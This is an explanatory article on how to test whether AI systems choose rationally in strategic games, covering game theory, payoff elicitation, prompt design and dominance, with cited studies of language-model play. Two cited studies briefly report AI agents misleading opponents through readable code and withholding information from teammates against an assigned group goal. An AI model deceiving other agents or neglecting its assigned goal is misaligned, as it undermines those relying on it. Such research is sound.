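# Testing whether AI systems act rationally when outcomes depend on other agents

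## Games, beliefs and rational choice

A test of strategic rationality checks whether an AI system chooses well when its result depends partly on what other agents do. Examples include setting a price against a competitor, bidding in an auction and bargaining over a contract. Most of the vocabulary used in these tests comes from game theory, the mathematical study of interacting decisions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern established as a field in 1944 with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

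Tests of rational choice in games are harder to mark than arithmetic tests because the best action usually depends on what the other agents are about to do. So an examiner often cannot call a choice right or wrong without first deciding what the system should have expected them to do.

### Rational choice by one agent

Game theorists borrow their idea of rationality from the theory of a single decision-maker. As Osborne (2002) explains in *An introduction to game theory*, an agent has a set of available actions and preferences among them, and it chooses rationally if it prefers no other available action to the one it chooses. The preferences may be selfish or generous and need only be consistent, so that an agent that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c.

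This requirement is weak because, as Osborne points out, someone can invent preferences for any single action under which no other action is better. An examiner who knows nothing about an agent's preferences therefore needs to observe several choices to show that it is irrational. For example, a diner who always orders the same dish when there are no specials, but switches to another regular dish because a special has appeared, is inconsistent whatever her tastes.

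Most real choices also involve uncertainty, so the agent needs a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the things it does not know. It also needs payoffs, numbers that measure how much it values each outcome. Multiplying the payoff of each possible outcome of an action by its probability and adding the results gives the action's expected payoff. An action is rational if no other available action has a higher expected payoff.

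Payoffs can differ from money. Osborne notes in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2004) that people who buy insurance seem to prefer a certain sum to a gamble that yields the same sum on average. They may still be maximising an expected payoff in which large losses count disproportionately more than small ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines an agent as economically rational if it can rank outcomes, work out which actions tend to lead to which outcomes, and act accordingly. The agent may do this by calculation or through dispositions that natural or market selection has built into it, so conscious deliberation isn't required. The definition is meant to cover bees and firms as well as people, and an AI system can qualify on the same terms.

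### When the other side is choosing too

Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island and using his goods to satisfy his wants as well as he can. He controls every variable that affects his result except things like the weather, which follows statistical laws, so he can assign it probabilities and still maximise. A trader's result in a market also depends on variables controlled by other people, who make their choices based partly on what they expect her to do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described her problem as "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems".

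The Stanford entry illustrates the difference with a river that has three bridges. The first is safe, the second is exposed to falling rocks, and the third has cobras. A traveller can watch for a while and estimate, say, a 10% chance of death from the rocks and 20% from the snakes. Watching does not change these risks, so the traveller should take the safe bridge. If the traveller is instead a fugitive, and an armed pursuer must choose one bridge to wait at, she will expect him at the safe bridge, so perhaps he should risk the rocks. But she can follow the same reasoning and wait by the rocks, and each further step of anticipation reverses the previous conclusion.

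Theorists disagree about how fundamental this difference is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern held that a player cannot treat the others' actions as one more statistical unknown, because the others also act on rational principles. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker took nearly the opposite view in a 1996 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes with approval. He held that there is "no special concept of rationality" for games. In his view, other agents' actions are facts about an uncertain world, just as earthquakes are, and what those agents want matters only because it helps to predict what they will do.

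For testing purposes, Stalnaker's position seems right about how an agent chooses but incomplete about how it forms beliefs. Once an agent has probabilities for what its rival will do, it picks an action by the same calculation that Crusoe makes about the weather. But to forecast a rival well, it has to consider the rival's incentives and perhaps the rival's own forecasts. An AI system could choose well and forecast badly, or the reverse. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A course in game theory*, separate the two in their opening definitions, where players are rational in that they pursue well-defined objectives, and reason strategically in that they take account of what they know or expect about others' behaviour.

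### The two-seller game

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, the information each has when choosing, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. One small example will serve throughout. Two sellers each decide whether to offer a premium or a budget product, and neither sees the other's decision before making its own. Both face the same payoffs:

| | Rival offers premium | Rival offers budget |
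|---|---|---|
| **Seller offers premium** | 0 | 4 |
| **Seller offers budget** | 3 | 1 |

Each seller does best by being different from the other, and would rather be the premium one.

Suppose a seller believes that the rival will go budget with probability q. Premium then has an expected payoff of 4q. Budget yields 1 with probability q and 3 with probability 1 − q, so its expected payoff is 3 − 2q. Premium is better when 4q is greater than 3 − 2q, which means q is above one half. A seller who puts the chance of a budget rival at 70% expects 2.8 from premium and 1.6 from budget. At 30%, the seller expects 1.2 from premium and 2.4 from budget. At 50%, both actions have an expected payoff of 2.

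An action is a best response to a belief if it has the highest expected payoff given that belief. Premium is the best response to any belief above 50%, budget is the best response to any belief below 50%, and both are best responses at 50%. This threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If the 4 in the table were an 8, a seller would rank the four outcomes the same way, but premium would be the best response to any belief above 30%.

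Neither action is dominated, meaning worse than another action whatever the rival does. Premium is better against a budget rival, and budget is better against a premium rival. So an examiner who sees only that an AI system chose premium cannot mark the choice right or wrong. By contrast, the high price is dominated in a price-setting example from Osborne's *Nash Equilibrium* (2002). A firm with a low price earns $1,200 instead of $1,000 if its rival's price is high, and $600 instead of losing $200 if its rival's price is low. An examiner could therefore mark the high price wrong whatever the firm expected, provided the firm cares only about its own profit in that one encounter.

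### Nash equilibrium and mixed strategies

Equilibrium play is one candidate for what a seller should expect. A Nash equilibrium, which Nash (1951) called an "equilibrium point" in *Non-Cooperative Games*, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Osborne breaks this into two conditions. Every player chooses a best response to its belief about the others, and every player's belief is correct. The second condition requires much more than ordinary rationality, because a seller can reason faultlessly from a mistaken forecast and end up far from equilibrium.

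In the two-seller game, it is an equilibrium for one seller to choose premium and the other to choose budget. The premium seller earns 4 and would drop to 1 by switching, and the budget seller earns 3 and would drop to 0. Swapping the sellers' roles gives a second equilibrium. If both choose premium or both choose budget, either seller would gain by switching alone.

The two-seller game has a third equilibrium, in which both sellers use mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a rule that picks actions at random with set probabilities. The standard example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each show a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose, so it makes sense to be unpredictable. In the two-seller game, each seller can go premium half the time and budget half the time. Against such a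 rival, both actions have an expected payoff of 2, so a seller loses nothing by randomising.

A seller whose rival randomises 50:50 would do equally well with any mix, or with no mixing at all. It has to randomise 50:50 itself only because any other mix would give the rival a reason to stop randomising. Half the time the two sellers choose the same product, and each averages 2, which is less than even the budget seller gets in the equilibria without randomising.

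Osborne also describes an interpretation of mixing in which no individual player randomizes. In a large population of sellers who meet at random, half might always go premium and half always budget. Every seller then faces a 50% chance of a budget rival, as before. So if an AI system always goes premium, a tester cannot conclude that it has departed from this equilibrium without first deciding whether the equilibrium describes one player or a population.

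Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. A game can have several equilibria, and he called a game "solvable" only if players can each pick any equilibrium strategy independently and still end up in an equilibrium. The two-seller game is not solvable in this sense. Each seller could choose premium because it is that seller's strategy in one of the equilibria, and both would then earn 0. Nash included a small game that also has two equilibria without randomising and one with it, and remarked that empirical tests showed a tendency toward one of them. His definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect that one over the others.

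Equilibrium therefore rules out neither premium nor budget. Premium fits one equilibrium, budget fits another, and the 50:50 mix allows either. An examiner still needs some account of which rival the system faced and what the system had reason to expect.

### Repetition, conflict and hidden information

So far the sellers have met only once. In such a one-shot game, a player has no reason to consider how its action will affect the rival's later behaviour, but in a repeated game it does. A seller might choose premium for several rounds, earning nothing, in the hope that its rival will give in and settle for budget. Giving up those earnings can be worthwhile if it leads to higher earnings later, but the same choice can be a mistake in a one-shot game, which has no later rounds.

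Games also differ in how far the players' interests conflict. SFI Press' *The Nash Equilibrium* defines a two-player zero-sum game as one where each player wins what the other loses. Matching Pennies is zero-sum, but the two-seller game is not, because both sellers gain when they avoid offering the same product.

Finally, players may see everything that has happened, as in chess, or have to act without seeing some of it, as in poker and the two-seller game. Game theorists call the second kind a game of imperfect information. A game has incomplete information when players are unsure about its structure, for instance when a seller does not know its rival's costs and therefore does not know its rival's payoffs.

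### What a test can measure

Suppose the rival in the two-seller game in fact goes budget 30% of the time. Budget is then the better action, worth 2.4 on average against 1.2 for premium. Four sellers with different beliefs and actions would score as follows:

| Belief that the rival goes budget | Action | Accurate belief? | Action fits belief? | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Budget | Yes | Yes | 2.4 |
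| 30% | Premium | Yes | No | 1.2 |
| 70% | Premium | No | Yes | 1.2 |
| 70% | Budget | No | No | 2.4 |

A test can measure the quality of the beliefs, the quality of the choice given those beliefs, and the payoff. From the payoff alone (the last column), we cannot distinguish the seller who got everything right from the one whose two mistakes cancelled out. Earnings from a single round are even less informative, because a premium seller will collect 4 three times in ten, which is more than a budget seller can ever earn.

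Testers score a belief by measuring its distance from a reference belief. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), which covers language models in games of imperfect information, uses total variation distance. With only two possibilities, this is the gap between the probabilities, so a belief of 70% against a reference of 30% is off by 0.4. In one setting, the models' stated beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 from the reference, only modestly better than the distance of about 0.35 for an agent that always called every possibility equally likely. The reference was the belief an equilibrium player would hold, so a system that perfectly forecast an opponent who did not play the equilibrium could still receive an imperfect score.

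The tester scores the choice by checking whether the action is a best response to the system's stated belief. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) checks the action against the whole set of best responses, so any action tied for best passes. For example, a seller who states a belief of exactly 50% passes with either product.

Language models can score well on choosing actions but poorly on identifying their opponents. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a model playing repeated games in which each side can cooperate or defect. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model identified what kind of player it faced only 26% of the time but chose the optimal action 87% of the time. It could do this because constant defection was a safe choice when it was unsure of the opponent's type.

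Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that models made poor use of useful information they carried about the opponent and the game. They trained simple statistical readouts to recover this information from the internal activity of three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Acting optimally on what the readouts recovered would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. It is less clear whether the information counts as belief, because a readout trained to be as accurate as possible may pick up information that didn't affect the model's choice.

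## Establishing what game the AI is playing

The calculations for the two-seller game assumed that each seller cares only about its own profit. Suppose instead that a seller wants to beat its rival, so its payoff is its own profit minus the rival's. Going premium against a budget rival now gives it 4 − 3 = 1, going budget against a premium rival gives it −1, and matching the rival gives it 0. Premium is therefore better whatever the rival does. An examiner can now mark the seller's choice as right or wrong, which was not possible under the original assumption, even though the products and profits are the same.

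The first step in any test is to fix the payoffs, the rules and what each player knows. Otherwise, when the system makes a surprising choice, the examiner cannot tell whether it reasoned badly or was reasoning well about a different game.

### Game protocols and games

Experimenters often claimed that people in laboratory games had violated Nash equilibrium or one of its refinements. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, thought most of these claims premature, because the experimenters had explained the rules and rewards carefully but had made little effort to find out what their subjects wanted.

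Weibull uses the term "game protocol" for the rules and material rewards together. A game also includes each player's preferences over everything that could happen, so people who follow the same protocol may be playing different games.

His example is a small version of ultimatum bargaining. A proposer has $100 to divide and can either split it evenly, which ends the matter, or propose to keep $90 and give the responder $10. The responder can accept the $10 or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Early experimenters predicted that the proposer would ask for $90 and the responder would accept. Weibull lists five hypotheses behind that prediction:

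1. The responder prefers the $90/$10 split to both players getting nothing.
2. The responder acts on its preferences.
3. The proposer knows, or is at least confident, that the responder has this preference and will act on it.
4. The proposer prefers $90 to an even split.
5. The proposer acts on its knowledge and preferences.

In experiments, many proposers offer a sizeable share and many responders reject small ones. Researchers first took this as evidence against subgame-perfect equilibrium, a refinement of Nash equilibrium in which players would also choose optimally at every later stage. Weibull replied that the results contradict only the five hypotheses taken together, and that the first is false. Many people would rather both players get nothing than accept a tenth of the money.

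Without that hypothesis, an even split can be rational. A proposer who cares only about expected money should ask for $90 only if the chance of acceptance is above 5/9, or about 56%. A proposer might also prefer to be fair. Without counting ties, each player can rank the three outcomes in six ways, so even this small protocol is compatible with 36 different games.

Preferences can also depend on how an outcome came about. Weibull cites experiments by Falk and colleagues in which responders' willingness to reject an offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. If the proposer's only alternative had been to keep everything, more responders would probably accept the $10. A tester therefore can't always infer payoffs from the final amounts of money.

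### A prisoner's dilemma with concern for the other player

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Tests of language models often use these points for the agent:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

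If the agent cares only about its own points and the players meet once, cooperation is a mistake. Now suppose the agent also values each of the other player's points at w times one of its own. Its payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 + w |

Suppose the agent values each of the other player's points at w times one of its own. If the other player defects, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the other player gains 4, so the agent should prefer to cooperate when w is above 1/4. If the other player cooperates, the agent loses 2 points by cooperating and the other player gains 3, so w must be above 2/3.

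An agent with w below 1/4 should always defect, and an agent with w above 2/3 should always cooperate. Between those values, the best action depends on the agent's belief, as in the two-seller game. With w at 1/2, the agent should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its opponent will cooperate is below two thirds, and defect if it thinks the chance is higher. So cooperation alone does not show a mistake, and an agent with w at 0.8 would be making a mistake if it defected.

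A fixed weight is only one way to care about others. Suppose an agent loses half a point for every point of difference between the players' scores. Against a cooperator, it gets 3 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting. Against a defector, it gets −2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. This agent therefore prefers to match its opponent's move, and no fixed positive weight on the opponent's score would produce that preference.

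### Whose payoffs count?

One answer is that the tester decides. Experimental economists have long used money to do this. By paying subjects for points, they can make the subjects value the points. *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976) called this approach induced value. *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) based it on the premise that people take the option that pays more if the choice costs them nothing and the options are otherwise identical.

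Researchers testing language models usually replace the payment with an instruction. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games where individual and collective interests conflict, including a prisoner's dilemma. They assumed, as game theorists normally do, that the payoffs capture everything the agent cares about, and noted that their games would not be real dilemmas otherwise. When the models played each other only once, the recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, defected almost every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

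If we take the instruction to fix the payoffs, GPT-4o made mistakes in the prisoner's dilemma. Some of its written reasoning supports this reading. Tewolde and colleagues saw cases where it recognised that an action was dominant but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Being unpredictable has no value when one action is best whatever the other player does.

Smith warned that subjects may care about other people's rewards or find the thinking tiresome, and that either can weaken the experimenter's control. He also warned that results vary more when instructions ask people to act as if profits were real than when the profits are real. An instruction to a language model looks more like this role-play than like payment. But developers train these models to follow instructions, and Tewolde and colleagues found almost no appeals to trust or social welfare in the models' reasoning about the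 one-shot games, so the models do seem to have adopted the goal.

The opposite view is that the dispositions a model acquires in training are part of its preferences. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, leans toward this view. Affonso ran 25 models through 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the points shown above. The prompts gave the rules, the number of rounds and the history of play. Affonso also planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so at scale.

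Cooperation rates ran from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The last round is the most revealing because the opponent can no longer retaliate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had cooperated more than half the time until then, but it stopped completely in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may not have been inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. That reasoning isn't needed in the last round, where the model only had to notice that defecting earns more points.

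Claude Opus 4.6 does not behave much like a player who puts a fixed weight on the other player's points. Such a player would find cooperation easiest to justify against a defector, but over the whole game the model cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. A dislike of inequality fits this pattern better, but a selfish player might also reciprocate in the early rounds to keep cooperation going.

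It is hard to infer preferences from behaviour because, as Osborne pointed out, any single choice will fit some preferences. The game theorist Ken Binmore has argued that choices define payoffs, so someone who cooperates cannot have been in a prisoner's dilemma. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, replies that players never choose among all the outcomes of a game. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth and she decides whether to accept. Darcy never chooses between being accepted and being refused, so his choices cannot define which he prefers.

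Lehtinen also points out that an experimenter who infers players' payoffs from their behaviour by assuming they follow a theory of rational play cannot use the same behaviour to test that theory. Likewise, if a tester infers from an AI model's cooperation that it values cooperation, the same cooperation can't count as evidence that the model is rational.

For most practical tests, the instruction seems the better starting point. A company that uses an AI system to set prices wants it to pursue the company's profit, and has reason to worry if it doesn't, whatever the cause. But a wrong answer then shows only that the system failed to pursue the assigned goal. To learn whether it reasoned badly or wanted something else, the tester needs evidence about its preferences from outside the game.

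### Asking for preferences before play

In *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*, Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017) first asked 164 people to rank eight pairs of payments. Each pair consisted of a payment to the subject and a payment to somebody else, such as €8 to the subject and €3 to the other person, or €7 to each. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters said they might draw two pairs at random and pay out the one the subject had ranked higher. Only 55% of subjects always ranked a larger payment to themselves above a smaller one.

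The subjects then played four games with these same payments, each game once and against a different anonymous opponent. In one game, each player got €7 if both cooperated and €4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got €8 and the other player got €3. These payments form a prisoner's dilemma, but the game isn't one for a player who would rather both get €7 than get €8 while the other gets €3.

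All 164 players could see their own rankings during the games, but only 80 could also see their opponent's. Brunner and colleagues compared the two groups on 147 decisions in which the opponent's ranking gave the opponent a dominant action and the player had none. In these cases, a player who knows the opponent's ranking can predict the opponent's action and respond to it. Players chose the equilibrium action 51% of the time when they saw their opponent's ranking and 29% when they did not.

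Guessing other people's preferences seems to be hard. Brunner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Paul Healy in which both players correctly predicted each other's rankings in only 64% of games. An examiner who knows both players' preferences should therefore not assume that the players know each other's.

Using stated preferences also improves predictions. *Nash equilibrium play in preference games* (Rau, 2021) found significantly more equilibrium play when the equilibrium was defined by people's rankings of the outcomes rather than by the money. Even so, *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more Nash equilibrium play?* (Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau, 2021) found that subjects were more likely to avoid their worst outcome, or to try for their best one, than to play the equilibrium.

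When one action was dominated according to a person's own ranking, the person still chose it about a quarter of the time. Either these rankings did not reflect what people wanted, or the people chose badly.

To adapt this method to language models, a tester could ask the model in a separate conversation to choose directly between outcomes, such as 5 points for itself and 0 for the other player, or 3 points each. Suppose the model prefers 5 for itself and 0 for the other player over 3 each, and 1 each over 0 for itself and 5 for the other player. If it then cooperates in a one-shot game with these payoffs, it has acted against its stated preferences, whatever it believes the other player will do.

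Knowing how an agent ranks the outcomes is not always enough to determine its best action. Suppose an agent gives the other player's payoff half the weight of its own (w = 1/2). It prefers getting 5 while the other player gets 0 to both getting 3, and it prefers getting 0 while the other player gets 5 to both getting 1. From these rankings, a tester can tell that the agent's best action depends on what it expects the other player to do, but not that it should switch from cooperating to defecting once it thinks the other player is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. To find that threshold, the tester would have to offer the agent choices between gambles.

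Weibull raises two further problems. Players may misstate their preferences if they expect opponents to see them, so it is safer to ask when they don't expect this. A player's preferences may also depend on the other player's. If two people will each be generous only towards a generous partner, the same protocol can produce a game between two generous players or a game between two selfish ones. Weibull suggests showing players each other's rankings, asking whether they want to change their own, and repeating this until nobody does.

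### Varying the instruction

Another remedy is to change the stated goal and see whether behaviour changes as it should. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses three objectives in repeated games where players write programs that their opponents can read. All three prompts tell the model to maximise its final score. One adds only that it should play efficiently and defend that score, another adds a wish to cooperate and not harm the opponent, and the third suggests misleading the opponent through the code.

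Adding a wish not to harm the opponent gives the opponent's score some weight, so a model that cooperates more may be responding correctly to new payoffs. The suggestion to mislead points out a tactic without changing the payoffs, so if it raises a model's score, the model had been missing an opportunity under the plain instruction.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separates the assigned goal from the agent's own reward. Agents need information from one another to complete their tasks, and the researchers instruct them all to maximise the group's total revenue. Sending information does not change the sender's own reward. An agent that withholds it is therefore failing at the assigned goal, and self-interest does not explain the failure.

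Testers can also vary the payoffs while keeping the instruction fixed. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplies every penalty in a prisoner's dilemma by the same factor. A rational agent that cares only about the penalties should make the same choices at every scale. But the prompt also includes a personality and a story about a criminal interrogation, which may give the agent other things to care about that do not scale with the penalties.

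Scaling the points can help identify those considerations. Suppose an agent values the act of cooperating at a fixed 1.5 points. With the points used above, it would cooperate against a defector, where it gives up 1 point by doing so, but not against a cooperator, where it gives up 2. If all the points in the game were divided by ten, it would cooperate with both. An agent that puts a fixed weight on the other player's points would behave the same at either scale.

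*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received a score for how similar their opponent was to them. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 had no qualitative effect. When the researchers raised the benefit of cooperation to the other player and held its cost fixed, models began to cooperate at lower levels of similarity. We would expect this both from models that put some weight on the other player's payoff and from models that expect a similar opponent to make the same choice they do.

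### What the prompt has to disclose

Even when the goal is clear, the best action can depend on facts that only the tester knows. The prompt should cover at least these:

- Who the opponent is. A person, a simple program and a copy of the same model may call for different forecasts, and the agent may care about them differently. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives a prompt in which the opponent follows a fixed policy that the model does not know. Defecting every round is best if that policy is to cooperate unconditionally, but not if it is to cooperate until the first defection. A tester who wants a single right answer must either reveal the policy or give the probabilities of the possible ones.
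- What the opponent knows. This includes the payoffs, the history of play and anything about the agent itself. *FAIRGAME* (2025) compares prisoner's dilemmas in which agents know their opponent's personality with others in which they don't. In games where opponents read each other's code, an agent also has to consider how its program will look to them.
- How many rounds there are. Two selfish players who know which round is last should defect in it, and if each can count on this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, or in any earlier one. With an 80% chance of another round each time, a selfish agent facing an opponent that cooperates until the first defection expects 15 points from always cooperating and 9 from always defecting. Hiding the number of rounds can therefore invalidate an answer key that depends on it.
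- Whether the agent will meet the same opponent again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with human players over 100 rounds. The people averaged 212 points with a fixed partner and 157 when partners changed. The model Qwen cooperated every time in both settings and scored 300 in each.

Prompts in published tests often describe only part of the game. The prompt in *SODE* (2026) gives the payoffs, the exact number of rounds, the fact that the co-player stays the same and the goal of maximising total score. It does not specify what kind of agent the co-player is or what its goal is.

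A model can also misread a complete prompt. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku played a prisoner's dilemma in Vietnamese with penalties at a tenth of their usual size. It appeared to misinterpret the numbers and maximised its penalties. A tester who looked only at the choices might have inferred a strange preference or a failure of strategic reasoning. To catch such errors, the tester can ask the model before play what number each player would get from each combination of actions, and whether a high or low number is better for that player.

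## Questions with one right answer

Some questions about the two-seller game have a single right answer once the payoffs are clear. One example is "Your rival has committed to the budget product. Which product should you offer?" The right answer is premium, because it then earns 4 and budget earns 1. Without the information about the rival's choice, the question has no single right answer.

That question has one right answer because it states what the rival will do. An examiner can also choose a game in which the best action is the same whatever the rival does. A less reliable method is to have the system work out what a rational rival would do and treat the result as certain.

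### Best response to a stated action

A best-response question gives the other player's action and asks for the best reply, so the examiner assumes nothing about how the other player thinks. The system only has to find its own payoffs against that action and pick the reply with the largest one.

The right answer should change when the other agent's stated action changes. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) contains an example in which it doesn't. A company must decide whether to spend money on marketing, and its only competitor has decided not to. Spending earns the company 10 and not spending earns it 3. If the competitor did spend, spending would still be better, by 5 to 0, so a system that ignored the competitor would answer correctly anyway. In the two-seller game, an examiner can ask once about a budget rival and once about a premium rival, and a system that ignores the rival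 will get one of the questions wrong.

The question can also give probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the rival chooses budget. If the payoffs are amounts of money, the question should include an instruction to maximise the average payoff, because a cautious seller might reasonably prefer a lower but steadier income.

### Dominant actions

An action is strictly dominant if it earns more than every alternative, no matter what the other players do. For a player who cares only about its own points, defection is strictly dominant in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The examiner doesn't have to assume that the other player is rational, and can even omit the other player's payoffs from the question.

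The examiner has to assume that the system's choice has no effect on the other player's. The examiner should therefore specify that the players choose at the same time and meet only once, and should avoid describing the opponent as a copy of the system. A system told that it is playing against a copy might conclude that the copy will do whatever it does, and some decision theorists think this is a good reason to cooperate.

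### The second-price auction

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 70 to a bidder. Its profit depends on its own bid and on the highest bid among its rivals:

| Highest rival bid | Bid 60 | Bid 70 | Bid 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 65 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 75 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding 80 instead of 70 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between the two. The bidder then pays more than 70 for an item worth 70. If the highest rival bid is 75, for example, the bidder loses 5. Bidding 60 instead of 70 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between 60 and 70, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. If the highest rival bid is 65, the bidder forgoes a profit of 5. The same argument works for any other bid, so bidding 70 is never worse.

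*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) shows that a bidder can find this answer by comparing neighbouring bids. Suppose bids are whole numbers and a bidder who ties with a rival loses. Raising a bid from 65 to 66 then matters only if the highest rival bid is exactly 65, and in that case the bidder gains 5. Raising it from 75 to 76 matters only if the highest rival bid is exactly 75, and in that case the bidder loses 5. So a bidder can start at any bid and move one step at a time, without comparing distant bids or guessing what its rivals will do.

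Bidding one's value is only weakly dominant, because other bids often do equally well. A bidder who is certain that nobody else will bid above 55 loses nothing by bidding 80. To mark 80 as wrong, the examiner has to assume the bidder should allow some chance of a rival bid between 70 and 80.

The examiner must also assume that the bidder knows what the item is worth to it and wants only its own profit. A spiteful bidder might bid above its value to make the winner pay more. The bidder's attitude to risk doesn't matter here, since no other bid ever earns more than a bid equal to its value.

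Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran this auction with three bidders whose values ranged from $0 to $49. They wanted to study errors, so they chose four models that make them: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. All four bid below their values on average, by between $0.50 (Claude) and $5.30 (Gemma). The models' most common written plan was to bid just under the item's value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in an auction where winners pay their own bids, but in a second-price auction bidders can't reduce the price they pay by bidding lower.

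Prompting the models to think about what others would bid increased the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. Describing what happens after a winning bid and after a losing bid reduced the error from $3.20 to $1.29, although the models stated the payment rule in their plans no more often than before. An examiner should therefore grade the bid and not rely on the explanation.

### Dominated actions

Choosing a dominated action is a mistake whatever the system expected, so again the examiner needs no assumption about the other player.

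With only two actions, avoiding a dominated action means choosing the dominant one. With three or more, there may be a dominated action but no dominant one. Suppose one seller in the two-seller game can also offer a mid-range product, which earns 1 against a premium rival and 2 against a budget rival. Premium earns less than mid-range against a premium rival, and budget earns less than mid-range against a budget rival, so neither dominates it. But a seller who tosses a coin between premium and budget averages 1.5 against a premium rival and 2.5 against a budget rival, so the coin toss dominates mid-range. An examiner who only compares individual actions with each other will miss this.

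Mid-range is better than premium only if the seller believes the chance of a budget rival is below one third, and better than budget only if the seller believes it is above two thirds, so no belief makes mid-range the best of the three. In two-player games, an action is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any belief.

### Iterated elimination

Iterated elimination starts by removing every player's dominated actions. Some of the remaining actions may now be dominated in the smaller game, so the process removes those too, and continues until no dominated actions are left. Raman and colleagues illustrate it with this game, in which the system's payoff comes first in each cell:

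| | Opponent plays K | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System plays K** | 13, 12 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **System plays L** | 5, 3 | 6, 12 | 9, 9 |
| **System plays M** | 11, 1 | 15, 1 | 17, 4 |

The system should not play L, because M earns it more against every action the opponent can take. L is a best response for the opponent only if it believes the system might play L, so ruling out L for the system rules it out for the opponent too. The process then stops, because for both players K is the best response to K and M is the best response to M.

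The system can reject its own L without assuming anything about the opponent. To reject the opponent's L, it has to know the opponent's payoffs and assume that the opponent is rational and expects the system to avoid L. In longer games, each further round adds a layer of assumptions about what the players believe about each other.

The question "What should you play?" would have no single right answer in this game, because two actions survive for each player. Raman and colleagues instead ask which action the system should not play and, given that, which action its opponent should not play. In two-player games, the surviving actions are called rationalizable. Both products are rationalizable in the original two-seller game, so the sellers can believe in each other's rationality and still not reach an equilibrium.

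The right answer also depends on the exact elimination rule. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) eliminates an action only if another single action earns strictly more whichever remaining actions the opponents choose. This rule would keep the mid-range product, which only a coin toss dominates. If an examiner also removes weakly dominated actions, the surviving actions, and therefore the answer key, can depend on the order of removal.

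### A one per cent doubt

Suppose a system chooses between Up and Down while its rival chooses between Left and Right. The rival earns 1 from Left and 0 from Right whatever the system does, so Right is dominated. The system's payoffs are:

| | Rival plays Left | Rival plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5 | −100 |
| **Down** | 4 | 4 |

Iterated elimination removes Right and then selects Up, since Up is then worth 5 and Down is worth 4. But if the rival has a 1% chance of playing Right by mistake, Up is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95. Down is still worth 4, so it is the better choice.

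Up is better only if the opponent's chance of making a mistake is below 1 in 105 (about 0.95%). Few real opponents justify that much confidence. In an experiment by Brunner and colleagues, people chose actions that were dominated, according to their own stated preferences, about a quarter of the time. Against an opponent who did that, Up would have an expected payoff of −21.25. An examiner who marks Down as irrational may be penalising a system for judging its opponent accurately.

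One remedy is to state in the question that the rival will certainly not choose a dominated action. Up is then the right answer, but this comes close to telling the system what the rival will do. Another remedy is to ask which action survives iterated elimination, but this tests whether the system can carry out the procedure, not whether it should act on the result.

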